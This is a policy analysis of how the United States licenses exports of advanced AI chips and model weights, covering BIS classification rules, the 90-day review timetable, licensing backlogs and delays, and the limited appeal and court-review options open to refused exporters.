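# Making AI chip and model-weight export licensing predictable, reviewable and resistant to political capture

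## How exports of AI chips and model weights are licensed

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, and who may receive them. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The processors that train and run large AI models are dual-use goods, so Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is in charge of them. BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiration date, and publishes its detailed rules as the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

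A license requirement bans an export unless BIS approves the particular deal, so the exporter must file an application and wait for a decision. If no license is required, the exporter may ship without seeking approval.

### What triggers a requirement

An exporter must establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it, according to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*. To identify the item, the exporter consults the Commerce Control List, which gives every controlled item a classification number. Advanced AI chips, meaning processors above certain performance thresholds, are classified under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The main measure is "total processing performance" (TPP), which is calculated from a chip's arithmetic speed and precision. In October 2023, the threshold for chips designed or marketed for data centers was a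 TPP of 4,800, according to a filing by the chipmaker Nvidia reported in Export Compliance Daily (2023). BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, in December 2024, according to Compute Law Blog.

Suppose a US company is selling Nvidia H200 processors in December 2026. If the buyer is a French company in France, the destination doesn't trigger a license requirement. If the buyer is a Malaysian company in Malaysia, the seller needs a license, because BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Malaysia and four other countries to the requirement on November 19, 2026, citing the risk that chips sent there end up elsewhere. If the Malaysian buyer has a US parent company, the seller doesn't need a license but must report the sale. If a buyer in France has a parent company in Beijing, the seller needs a license, since the requirement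 covers companies headquartered in China, or in any other country under a US arms embargo, wherever they operate. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates this rule. A sale to a wholly French buyer can also require a license because of its end use, if the seller knows that the buyer's data center will supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

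US law also applies after the first sale. A Malaysian firm that resells the chips to China makes a "reexport", which needs its own license. The EAR can also cover a foreign-made chip if it is the direct product of US technology, which is how Washington controls processors made in Taiwan.

In January 2025, BIS created a control-list entry for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, but it never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company that sent unpublished weights to a blacklisted firm could still need a license, because bans on particular end users and end uses cover everything under the EAR. For years, BIS did not consider renting out chips over the internet an export. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*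 (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion.

### Licenses, exceptions and trusted buyers

A license covers only the items, parties and end use that the applicant described, and BIS can revoke it without notice under the rules in its *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*.

A license exception is a general permission in BIS's regulations. An exporter who decides that a sale meets the exception's conditions can ship without applying for a license. Exceptions are mostly unavailable when the obstacle is a forbidden end user or end use.

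A standing authorization for a trusted buyer, which BIS calls validated end-user status, falls between the two. BIS approves the buyer once, and suppliers can then send it certain goods without a license for each shipment. BIS can also withdraw the status, as it did for three Chinese facilities effective at the end of 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

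The important difference for system design is how often officials exercise judgment. They do so once, in public, for all exporters when they create an exception, once per buyer when they approve a trusted buyer, and once per application when they require licenses. Reviewing every application lets officials look at the facts of each sale, but it also gives them the most chances to do someone a favor.

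### Who decides, and from what starting point

BIS receives each application and reviews the item, its use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review any application. Energy concentrates on nuclear matters. BIS controls AI chips for "regional stability", which is mainly the concern of Defense and State. If the departments disagree, the dispute goes up through a series of committees and can reach the President.

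When it released the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's security policy staff. The EAR do not name either as a reviewer. Writing a rule is different from deciding a license, and presidents are entitled to direct policy. Still, an applicant trying to predict a chip licensing decision probably has to watch more offices than those named in the EAR.

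A published review policy sets the starting point for officials judging an application. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they start with no stated leaning. BIS also has a presumption of approval, which it now applies to some civilian goods for Syria.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the government would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) links the announcement to a 25 percent tariff. Five weeks later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Exporters still needed a license, but BIS expected about 100 more applications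 a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. A presumption of denial therefore works partly by discouraging applications, an effect that a count of refusals misses. Case-by-case review encourages applications but gives applicants little indication of whether they will be approved.

### The Entity List and "is informed" letters

BIS has two ways to aim a requirement at particular companies, and they differ most in who gets to know.

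The Entity List is a public list of foreign parties to whom exports need a license that BIS usually refuses. Most license exceptions don't apply to them. To list a party, the government needs reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that the party is involved in activities against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved (BIS, 2023). BIS added 143 entities in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier. In September 2025 it extended the list to any company at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended that extension during trade talks with China. The suspension is due to end on November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

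BIS can privately require a single company to get a license for certain sales by sending it an "is informed" letter. ECRA lets the Commerce Secretary tell exporters that they need a license either by changing a rule or "individually by specific notice". The law firm Miller & Chevalier explains that a deputy assistant secretary at BIS, or a designee, sends the letter, which informs the company that the sales carry an unacceptable risk. BIS says that under most of the provisions that allow such letters, goods already on their way must stop too.

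Nvidia received one of these letters on August 26, 2022. It imposed a licensing requirement, "effective immediately", on exports of the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) reported Nvidia's warning that it could lose about $400 million in sales that quarter and might have trouble completing the H100. Its competitor AMD also received a letter. McPherson (2022), in *BIS "Individual" Notice Impose New Export Licensing Requirement on Certain NVIDIA Chips*, identifies the legal basis as a section of the EAR about military end users. The general rule came six weeks later, on October 7, and Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes it as a follow-up to the letters.

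The government has also used these letters to apply a published rule early. BIS's new chip thresholds were due to take effect on November 17, 2023, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that they applied to its products immediately. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, needed a license because of the risk that buyers would use it in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Outsiders know about these letters largely because Nvidia and AMD are publicly traded and disclosed them to investors, in filings that a privately held company would not have had to make.

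### Chip controls from October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | BIS issued the first general controls on advanced AI chips for China | Wilson Sonsini |
| November 17, 2023 | BIS extended the requirement to Chinese-headquartered buyers in other countries | BIS |
| December 2024 | BIS added high-bandwidth memory | Compute Law Blog |
| January 15, 2025 | BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and some model weights | Miller & Chevalier |
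| April 2025 | The government imposed license requirements on Nvidia's H20 and some AMD chips by individual notice | Export Compliance Daily |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and stopped enforcing it | Miller & Chevalier |
| December 8, 2025 | President Trump announced H200 sales to China | Flanagan and colleagues |
| January 15, 2026 | BIS moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review | BIS |
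| May 31, 2026 | BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers still applied | BIS |
| November 19, 2026 | BIS restricted remote access, added five countries and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

The November rule is in force as of early December 2026, and BIS is taking public comments on it until January 19, 2027.

### Three tests for a licensing system

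Hardly anyone argues for licensing that is erratic or corrupt, so words like "predictable" are only useful with a test attached.

A licensing system is predictable if an applicant can forecast both the outcome and the date of a decision from what the government has published. US chip licensing did not meet this standard for a year and a half after May 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations while BIS declined to enforce it, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts still applied. A year into this period, exporters were asking BIS whether they needed a license to sell to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, which they did.

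A licensing decision is reviewable if someone independent of the original decision can find an error and correct it. An inspector who can read the whole file but change nothing does not meet this test, nor does a judge who can overturn a denial but is not allowed to see the evidence behind it.

Capture means using the licensing power for private gain, political reward or punishment instead of its legal purpose. Licensing resists capture if a favor would leave a record and could be reversed. This is hardest to ensure for approvals. ECRA directs the Commerce Secretary to tell applicants why a license was denied, but the same provision does not require reasons for approvals, and a company that has received a favor will not appeal it.

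A licensing system can meet one of these goals and fail another. Refusing every application would be perfectly predictable, and so would selling licenses at a posted price. A system with generous appeals could take two years to reach a decision, by which time the chip might be obsolete.

Officials have discretion for good reasons. Threats change, and companies adapt to the rules. After the October 2022 rule, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its chips that stayed under the thresholds, and a year later the government had to extend the controls to those chips too. Explaining a denial may expose the intelligence sources behind it, so BIS gives its specific grounds only as far as national security and foreign policy allow. A month's warning of a new control would give sellers a month to ship before it took effect, and preventing that is the most likely reason for the October 2023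 letter. Discretion can also help applicants, since an official can approve a harmless sale that a rigid rule would have blocked.

An official who can stop one company's sales in a day by private letter can do so for a bad motive as easily as a good one, and outsiders cannot tell whether the official has a secret reason or none. Some checks on this power would cause much less delay than others. Recording who asked for a letter, and why, in a sealed file on the day it goes out would take perhaps an hour. A hearing before the letter takes effect could take weeks, and the chips would be shipped in the meantime.

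## How an application moves and where it waits

On paper, every application for a chip license gets a decision within 90 days or goes to the President. Executive Order 12981, Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), set this timetable, and BIS carried it over with small changes into section 750.4 of the EAR. The 90 days are calendar days, counted from when BIS registers the application in its electronic system.

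### The 90-day timetable

An application that the departments dispute at every level would move as follows.

| By day | Who must act | What they must do | If they miss the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | BIS | Decide, ask for information, return the application or refer it to other departments | No stated consequence |
| 39 | Defense, State and Energy | Recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial | BIS treats silence as no objection |
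| 53 | Chair of the Operating Committee | Decide, if the departments disagree | No stated consequence |
| 58 | A dissenting department | Appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | The chair's decision is final |
| 69 | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Decide by majority vote | No stated consequence |
| 74 | A dissenting department | Appeal to the Export Administration Review Board | The committee's decision is final |
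| 85 | Export Administration Review Board | Decide by majority vote | No stated consequence |
| 90 | A dissenting department | Appeal to the President | The board's decision is final |

The stages add up to exactly 90 days (9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5), leaving no slack if one runs late. The President has no deadline.

During the 30-day review, a department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite a basis in both the statute and the regulations, while one that recommends approval doesn't have to give reasons. If the departments agree, the case never reaches a committee.

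If the reviewing departments disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, considers their recommendations and decides alone. The applicant can present information in person at an open session. Only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, can appeal the decision to the Advisory Committee, which is made up of assistant secretaries. Only the head of a department can appeal further to the Review Board, which is made up of cabinet secretaries. Commerce chairs all three bodies. The original order also gave a vote to an arms control agency that no longer exists, so there are usually four voting departments, and the regulation has no rule for a tie.

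The last column of the table matters most for system design. A department that misses its date loses its say, but nothing happens when BIS or one of the committees misses one. An appeal also requires a disagreement and a decision. A Commerce official who wanted to stall a company quietly would therefore hold its application after every department had supported it, because the other departments would have no decision to appeal and the applicant would have no way to escalate the case.

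### What stops the clock

Several kinds of delay don't count toward the 90 days under the text that BIS publishes:

- any delay that the applicant agrees to, including time spent answering questions or negotiating changes after BIS has announced that it intends to deny the license
- time that a reviewing department spends waiting for information it has requested
- a pre-license check, in which US officials verify the foreign buyer, provided that they request it within five days of deciding they need it and report the analysis within five days
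- a request for a foreign government's assurance about how the buyer will use the goods, with short limits on each step
- consultation with other governments, or a multilateral review, where an international arrangement requires it
- notice to Congress of certain sensitive exports
- security plans for satellite launches

The last two are BIS's additions to the list in the 1995 order.

Pre-license checks can't explain much of the waiting, because BIS completed 54 of them in fiscal 2025 while handling roughly 30,000 applications. The delay caused by questions to the applicant is harder to assess, because the regulation doesn't limit how many BIS may ask.

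BIS can also reset the clock by returning an application "without action", which it does when the application has a serious defect that BIS can't correct. A resubmitted version counts as new, so an exporter could wait 80 days, get the application back and start again at day zero without BIS breaching the timetable.

Denials take even longer. BIS must send notice of its intent to deny within five days of its decision, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice unless BIS says it has changed its decision. If BIS decides on day 90 to deny an application, the company might not have a final answer until day 140, even if no one paused the time limits.

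### How binding the deadline is

The 90 days come from Clinton's executive order, not from the statute, though people on all sides, including BIS, call them "statutory". Clinton issued the order under emergency powers because, as he told Congress at the time, the previous export control law had expired in August 1994. Congress passed a permanent law in 2018 but left the number out.

ECRA requires a procedure that ensures decisions "in an expeditious manner", but it doesn't define the phrase. The statute, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, mentions a 30-day goal and the 1995 order only in provisions headed "Sense of Congress", which record an opinion and create no duty. In the first, Congress asks the Secretary to make "best efforts" to finish applications generally within 30 days. In the second, it says export licensing "should be consistent with" the order's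 procedures.

The order is no firmer, since its final section describes it as a measure for the internal management of the executive branch that gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government. The remaining source for the deadline is the regulation, in which BIS states that it "will" resolve or refer every application within 90 days. This is a real commitment, but BIS can rewrite the regulation. A bipartisan House bill introduced in April 2026 would direct BIS to decide within 90 days, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. That provision would be unnecessary if ECRA already contained the deadline.

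### What the official average leaves out

In fiscal 2023, BIS processed 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days and denied 2 percent, according to a Reuters story in Marine Link, *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025). BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives averages of 60 days for calendar 2024 and 62 days for calendar 2025, when BIS processed about 30,500 applications. BIS calls this processing expeditious, arguing that 62 days is well below 90 days and about the same as the year before, despite a 43-day government shutdown.

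This defense is partly right. Most of the increase since 2023 had happened by the end of 2024, before the current leadership arrived. The shutdown in the last quarter of 2025 also added delay, but BIS would still have been much slower than in 2023 without it. If a quarter of the year's decisions came in those three months and each lost the full 43 days, the shutdown added about 11 days to the annual average.

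The bigger problem is that the average covers only applications that BIS has finished. Suppose that exporters file 1,000 applications, and BIS decides 900 of them in 30 days each and holds the other 100 for 300 days. The true average is

(900 × 30 + 100 × 300) / 1,000 = 57 days.

While the 100 applications are still waiting, BIS would report an average of 30 days, and that figure would rise only when it decided them. An agency that clears its backlog therefore looks slower than one that doesn't, and an application that BIS never decides is never counted. A short average also wouldn't prove that licensing was sound, since officials who can delay an application can also rush one through to approval.

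The size of the backlog at the end of 2025 is not public, but there are signs that it grew. In TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, Bloomberg reporters cite two people who said BIS processed roughly 25 percent fewer licenses in 2025. Another person, who defended the bureau, said applications fell by 15 percent. If both figures are right and BIS was keeping up with applications in 2024, the backlog grew in 2025 by about a tenth of a year's applications.

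Congress has also had trouble getting the numbers. In a July 2026 letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked how many applications BIS had received and how many it had processed. She also asked whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee were still meeting regularly, and requested the annual report for 2024. A 2025 amendment to ECRA, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Licensing*, requires reports to Congress on applications involving blacklisted firms in China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS must give the submission date and the decision for each application, but not the date of the decision, so Congress can't calculate how long the application took. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require a count of applications pending for 90 days or more, with a summary of the reasons.

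### What exporters report

Two surveys from 2026 report much longer waits than the official average. The first, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, drew on 31 usable responses collected between January and March from export compliance staff at US technology firms. Of those who gave an average review time, 56 percent put it above 180 days, including 33 percent who put it at 300 days or more. Only 22 percent reported an average within the 90-day limit.

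These percentages describe very few companies. CSIS reports median waits for 27 firms, so 56 percent apparently means 15 firms. CSIS distributed the survey through three industry associations whose members want faster licensing, and firms with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer. About two-thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and nearly all were large.

The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, ran the second survey in July. Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* reports that 66 percent of companies had licenses pending for at least three months and 31 percent for one to two years. Most said that comparable applications had taken one to three months before the current administration. This survey also had 31 respondents, some questions drew only about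 20 answers, and the council's members are more exposed to China-related delays than the average exporter. The 31 percent is also a share of companies rather than applications, so it would include a firm with one application stuck for a year and fifty that BIS approved in a month.

The two surveys don't contradict the official 62-day average, but they can't show that the typical application takes six months. BIS averages over everything it licenses, from firearms to fracking equipment, while the surveys mostly reached companies selling sensitive technology. The CSIS survey also counts each firm once, however many applications it files. And companies probably counted every day they waited, including days when the official clock had stopped. The surveys do show that some applications wait far longer than the average suggests. Someone planning a chip sale to China should give the surveys more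 weight than the 62-day average.

Buyers in friendly countries also wait. Data that the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its members show that licenses for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. The person who defended BIS to Bloomberg replied that chips for allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. If that is right, the 76-day average covers the difficult cases.

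### Why applications wait

BIS has been short of licensing staff for years. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. The number of applications it processed rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023, from about 114 to 174 per position. BIS had not done any bureau-wide workforce planning since 2016.

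Still, BIS averaged 38 days in 2023 with that workload, so a flat headcount can't fully explain what followed. The loss of experienced people probably mattered more. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the licensing and rulemaking staff had left by April 2026, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. BIS received a 23 percent budget increase for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement.

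Some delay comes from how departments share information. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, the other departments review them in a classified one, and BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a third site that few outside reviewers can open. Energy officials told GAO they didn't always know such a report existed. Reviewers from other departments said they had sometimes recommended denial just to start a formal dispute, because BIS has to share more information at that stage. An application can therefore go to committee even though nobody opposes it.

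License conditions also cause disputes. Defense officials said BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, and said the conditions repeated the exporter's own assurances or didn't apply to the sale. In 2023 it agreed to send such disagreements to the committees instead, which it said lengthens processing.

Applications also wait during a policy hold, when officials stop work on a whole group of them while leaders decide what the policy should be. In February 2025, BIS put many new applications on hold, and the online portal showed applicants the status "Hold Without Action". Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reported that the agency expected processing to recover as political appointees arrived. BIS resumed some processing late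 that month, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025), but lawyers believed it was still holding sensitive applications for China. More than a dozen former officials, lawyers and industry representatives said BIS had never told them what it was looking for in the review. Bloomberg describes an instruction, still in effect in March, for licensing officers to suspend all processing. In June, a BIS official acknowledged long licensing times, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion* (2025).

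A public promise did not necessarily end a hold. Nvidia announced on July 14, 2025 that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that sales would go ahead. More than two weeks later, sources told Reuters that BIS had not issued any.

Senior officials have also reviewed individual applications themselves. During the February 2025 hold, a former export control official wrote to senators that staff were printing out applications the departments already agreed on, so that the acting under secretary could "personally decide the outcome". The letter called this a direct violation of ECRA, which is doubtful because ECRA gives the licensing power to the Commerce Secretary, who can delegate it, and the departments had already taken part. But the practice adds a step that isn't in the timetable and has no deadline.

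Jeffrey Kessler, who became under secretary in March 2025, has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, several people told Bloomberg. They said that he has an IT system for this and that Lutnick often demands the final word. BIS handles more than a hundred licenses a day, so spending five minutes reading each would take over eight hours.

The administration's defenders dispute much of this account. The person familiar with BIS's operations called the claims about Lutnick false and denied that closer control had caused a backlog. The White House said that the days of "rubberstamping" were over. BIS makes a similar argument in its annual report, contrasting more than 2,100 licenses that the Biden administration granted for companies on the Entity List with 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. A government may reasonably decide that its predecessor approved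 too much, but it could act on that decision by denying applications rather than leaving them pending, and companies would at least have an answer.

The stage at which an application waits gives some indication of the cause. Respondents to the CSIS survey described long waits before BIS assigned a licensing officer, which suggests a shortage of staff. Several also said that applications for China seemed to stop at the final approval stage until BIS's leadership issued guidance, which suggests a policy hold or personal review. Firms that named China as a main market reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others. The second group had only seven firms, but if their experience is at all typical, a hold on China can't be the only cause of delay. An export consultant also told Reuters about delays for sensors, radars and sonar going to Latin America.

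### Paying to learn an application's status

Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out the status of an application. Others said they had hired lawyers to get information that BIS used to share routinely. ECRA requires "transparency to applicants on the status" of their applications, so these companies were paying for information the law already entitled them to. Small exporters are less likely to be able to afford such a lawyer or know which one to call.

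This is only a few companies' account of their own behavior, and paying for a status update is not the same as paying for a license. But it fits with other evidence that the ordinary channels have become harder to use. In the US-China Business Council survey, 57 percent of companies complained of unreliable communication from licensing officers. As recently as November 2026, *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) described the Commerce Department as engaging less with industry.

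Soon after taking office, Kessler urged staff to limit their contact with companies, and he later asked them to enter all meetings in a spreadsheet, according to Reuters's sources. But Bloomberg's sources say Kessler tells companies that complain about delays to call him to get a license approved. To guard against favors, a contact log would need to include those calls as well as meetings.

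## What an applicant can challenge today

An exporter whose license application BIS plans to deny can contest the decision with the licensing staff, then appeal to the head of the bureau, and then try to sue in federal court. BIS controls the first two steps. Court review is almost entirely unavailable because Congress has exempted export licensing from the law that people normally use to sue a federal agency.

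### Objections and appeals inside BIS

A refusal starts with an intent-to-deny letter. Under *Part 750* of its regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must use the letter to cite the legal basis for refusing, name an employee who can discuss the case and describe any changes to the application that would lead it to reconsider. The list of changes is probably the most useful part, since an exporter might save the sale by dropping one customer or shipping fewer chips. BIS can leave out its specific reasons if they are sensitive.

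The exporter can reply within 20 days, but BIS doesn't have to answer unless it changes its decision, so the exporter may never learn whether anyone read its arguments.

Once the refusal becomes final, the exporter has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Part 756* requires a full written statement from the exporter and leaves nearly everything else to the Under Secretary, who can refuse a hearing, consult anyone and reject any recommendation. The Under Secretary must issue a written decision, with reasons, within "a reasonable time", which the rule doesn't define. That decision is final. The original decision normally stays in force during the appeal, which matters much more to a company whose license BIS has revoked than to one that never had a license.

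The regulation accurately calls this appeal a "reconsideration", because the Under Secretary either decides it or delegates it to another BIS official. If Under Secretary Kessler reviews nearly every license, as Bloomberg's sources say, a refused applicant may be appealing to the person who refused the license.

Nobody can use even this procedure to contest a regulation or to get off the Entity List. A listed company can ask the End-User Review Committee, the interagency body that manages the list, for removal, but it can't appeal if the committee refuses. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, argues that the committee should give listed companies fact-based reasons and adopt a more realistic timetable for removals. The procedure doesn't exclude "is informed" letters, so a company that receives one can apparently appeal, though it must obey the letter while the appeal is pending.

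### The exemption from the APA

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires most federal agencies to invite public comment before they issue most rules. It also lets a court overturn a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion", or order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed.

The Export Control Reform Act exempts "the functions exercised" under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821(a)). The two exceptions concern penalties, so an exporter is entitled to a formal hearing if the Bureau of Industry and Security wants to fine it, but not if the bureau denies it a license.

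The list of exempted sections omits section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so companies can still sue for records. In October 2025 a federal judge ruled that BIS had not justified withholding documents about its Entity Listing of the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). Such a suit can't reverse a listing, though it may reveal the reasons for it.

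The exemption is much older than ECRA. Congress adopted the first comprehensive peacetime export controls in 1949, according to the Congressional Research Service. Cordell finds in *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979* that legislators kept those controls out of the courts partly because they saw foreign policy as a matter for the executive. The 1979 Act continued the exemption in section 13(a), the direct predecessor of section 4821(a).

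But the 1979 Act lapsed more than once, and during the gaps presidents kept the same regulations in force under an emergency powers statute that has no such exemption. Cordell describes a case from a gap in 1984, in which a maker of radiation-shielding windows sued after Commerce refused it a license to supply nuclear power plants in India. Commerce argued that export controls were too closely tied to foreign policy for a court to review. The judge let the case proceed because the company was disputing how Commerce had applied its rules to one sale, not the policy behind them. The Act last lapsed in 2001. On that judge's reasoning, a refused applicant could have challenged the decision under the APA from then until 2018, when Congress put the exemption into ECRA.

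In 1990 the House voted to allow APA review of everything except the choice of which goods to control. A Senate committee's bill kept the exemption, and President George H. W. Bush pocket-vetoed the export act that Congress later passed.

### Claims that courts still hear

Courts will still hear claims that BIS violated the Constitution, as well as *ultra vires* claims, which allege that it plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave it. One of the clearest statements of both comes from a criminal case.

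In the early 1980s, Ognian Bozarov, a Bulgarian trade official, arranged through a Dutch company to buy American equipment for making computer disks. The equipment needed an export license, though Bozarov said his partners had told him it didn't. Prosecutors charged him in 1983, and he was arrested about seven years later when he arrived in San Francisco. The trial judge dismissed the charges, reasoning that Congress could not both give the Commerce Department the power to make export rules and shield it from court review.

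Writing for the federal appeals court in the western states, Nelson (1992) reversed that decision in *United States of America v. Ognian Bozarov*. Nelson held that the Constitution requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but doesn't always require a court to check that the agency followed it. Nelson added that foreign policy changes quickly and needs uniform rules, so it would be disastrous if one appeals court allowed computer exports that another thought illegal. Nelson also relied on the fact that courts could still review some claims. Refusing every application from a minority group would raise a constitutional claim, and a court could stop Commerce from controlling exports for a purpose outside the statute.

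An exporter rarely has a constitutional claim because, as Cordell notes, there is no general constitutional right to trade internationally. A company would probably have a claim if it could prove that BIS had denied it a license in retaliation for its political views. That would be hard to prove, since the licensing file is confidential and an official can usually find a plausible security reason to put in it.

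At least one claim that BIS exceeded its powers has succeeded. In the 1980s an administrative law judge cleared an exporter named Dart of illegally shipping equipment to Czechoslovakia. A Commerce official reversed the ruling, fined Dart $150,000 and banned him from exporting for 15 years. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the official could not reverse the ruling because the statute only allowed the official to "affirm, modify, or vacate" it.

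Few errors are that easy to see in the text of a statute, as the Chinese textile company Changji Esquel discovered. In July 2020 Commerce put Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List for using forced labor. Changji denied the charge and asked a court to suspend the listing. It pointed out that ECRA directs Commerce to list foreign parties under a policy concerned with weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on infrastructure, while human rights appear in a different paragraph.

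The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022). ECRA also lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute, and one of the statute's stated aims is protecting human rights. The question might have been close under ordinary APA review, but this was an *ultra vires* suit, which the court, repeating an earlier description, called "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The company had to show that Commerce had broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition, and the court gave the government extra deference because the subject was foreign policy.

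The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, but its reasoning applies well beyond Xinjiang. Katsas doubted that a company can bring an *ultra vires* claim over an agency's breach of its own regulations, and regulations provide many of a license applicant's protections, including the 90-day limit and the right to appeal. The court also refused to examine whether Commerce had the "specific and articulable facts" that its rules require for a listing. On this reasoning, if BIS refused a license because it had confused two companies with similar names, the applicant would have no remedy in court.

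In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Moloney still expects courts to continue to uphold broad Entity List decisions. That seems right, because the main obstacle for Changji was the exemption, which *Loper Bright* did not change.

No court appears to have ruled on the refusal of an export license for AI chips. A court could hear a challenge to the arrangement for selling Nvidia's H200 to China, because ECRA bans fees "in connection with" license applications and the Constitution bans taxes on exports. But the government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff, and no court seems to have interpreted the ban on fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A judge might well find it debatable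 whether the ban covers such a tariff, in which case the government would win an *ultra vires* suit.

### Challenges to the Pentagon's company list

The Defense Department keeps its own list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, under Section 1260H. Like BIS, it judges Chinese firms' military ties, often from classified material. The direct legal consequences are milder, since a listed company mainly loses access to US government contracts and funding, while a company on the Entity List loses access to US goods. But Section 1260H has no exemption from the APA, so comparing the two lists is a fair test of what the exemption does.

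Companies have won several of these cases. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington blocked the Pentagon's listings of the phone maker Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung under an earlier law. The latest example is *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. WuXi, which develops and makes drugs for other companies, was added to the list in June 2026 with a one-sentence justification. It saw the internal report behind that sentence only after it sued. The Pentagon had relied on a 5.32 percent stake held by a fund linked to a state aviation company, some studies with universities under a defense agency's supervision, and one study a subsidiary had conducted with a military hospital. On August 7, the judge found that the listing was probably arbitrary and suspended it, 57 days after WuXi sued.

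A week later the drone maker DJI lost most of its case. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon could infer from a news article that DJI was receiving Chinese state subsidies. The court also refused to make the Pentagon explain why it had not listed other companies that DJI considered similar. But the Pentagon also had to show that DJI contributed to China's defense industry, and it had blacked out all of its explanation except the heading. The lower court had relied instead on arguments from the government's lawyers. Garcia held that a court can uphold a decision only for the reasons the agency actually had, and sent the case back so that the lower-court judge could read the classified version of the explanation.

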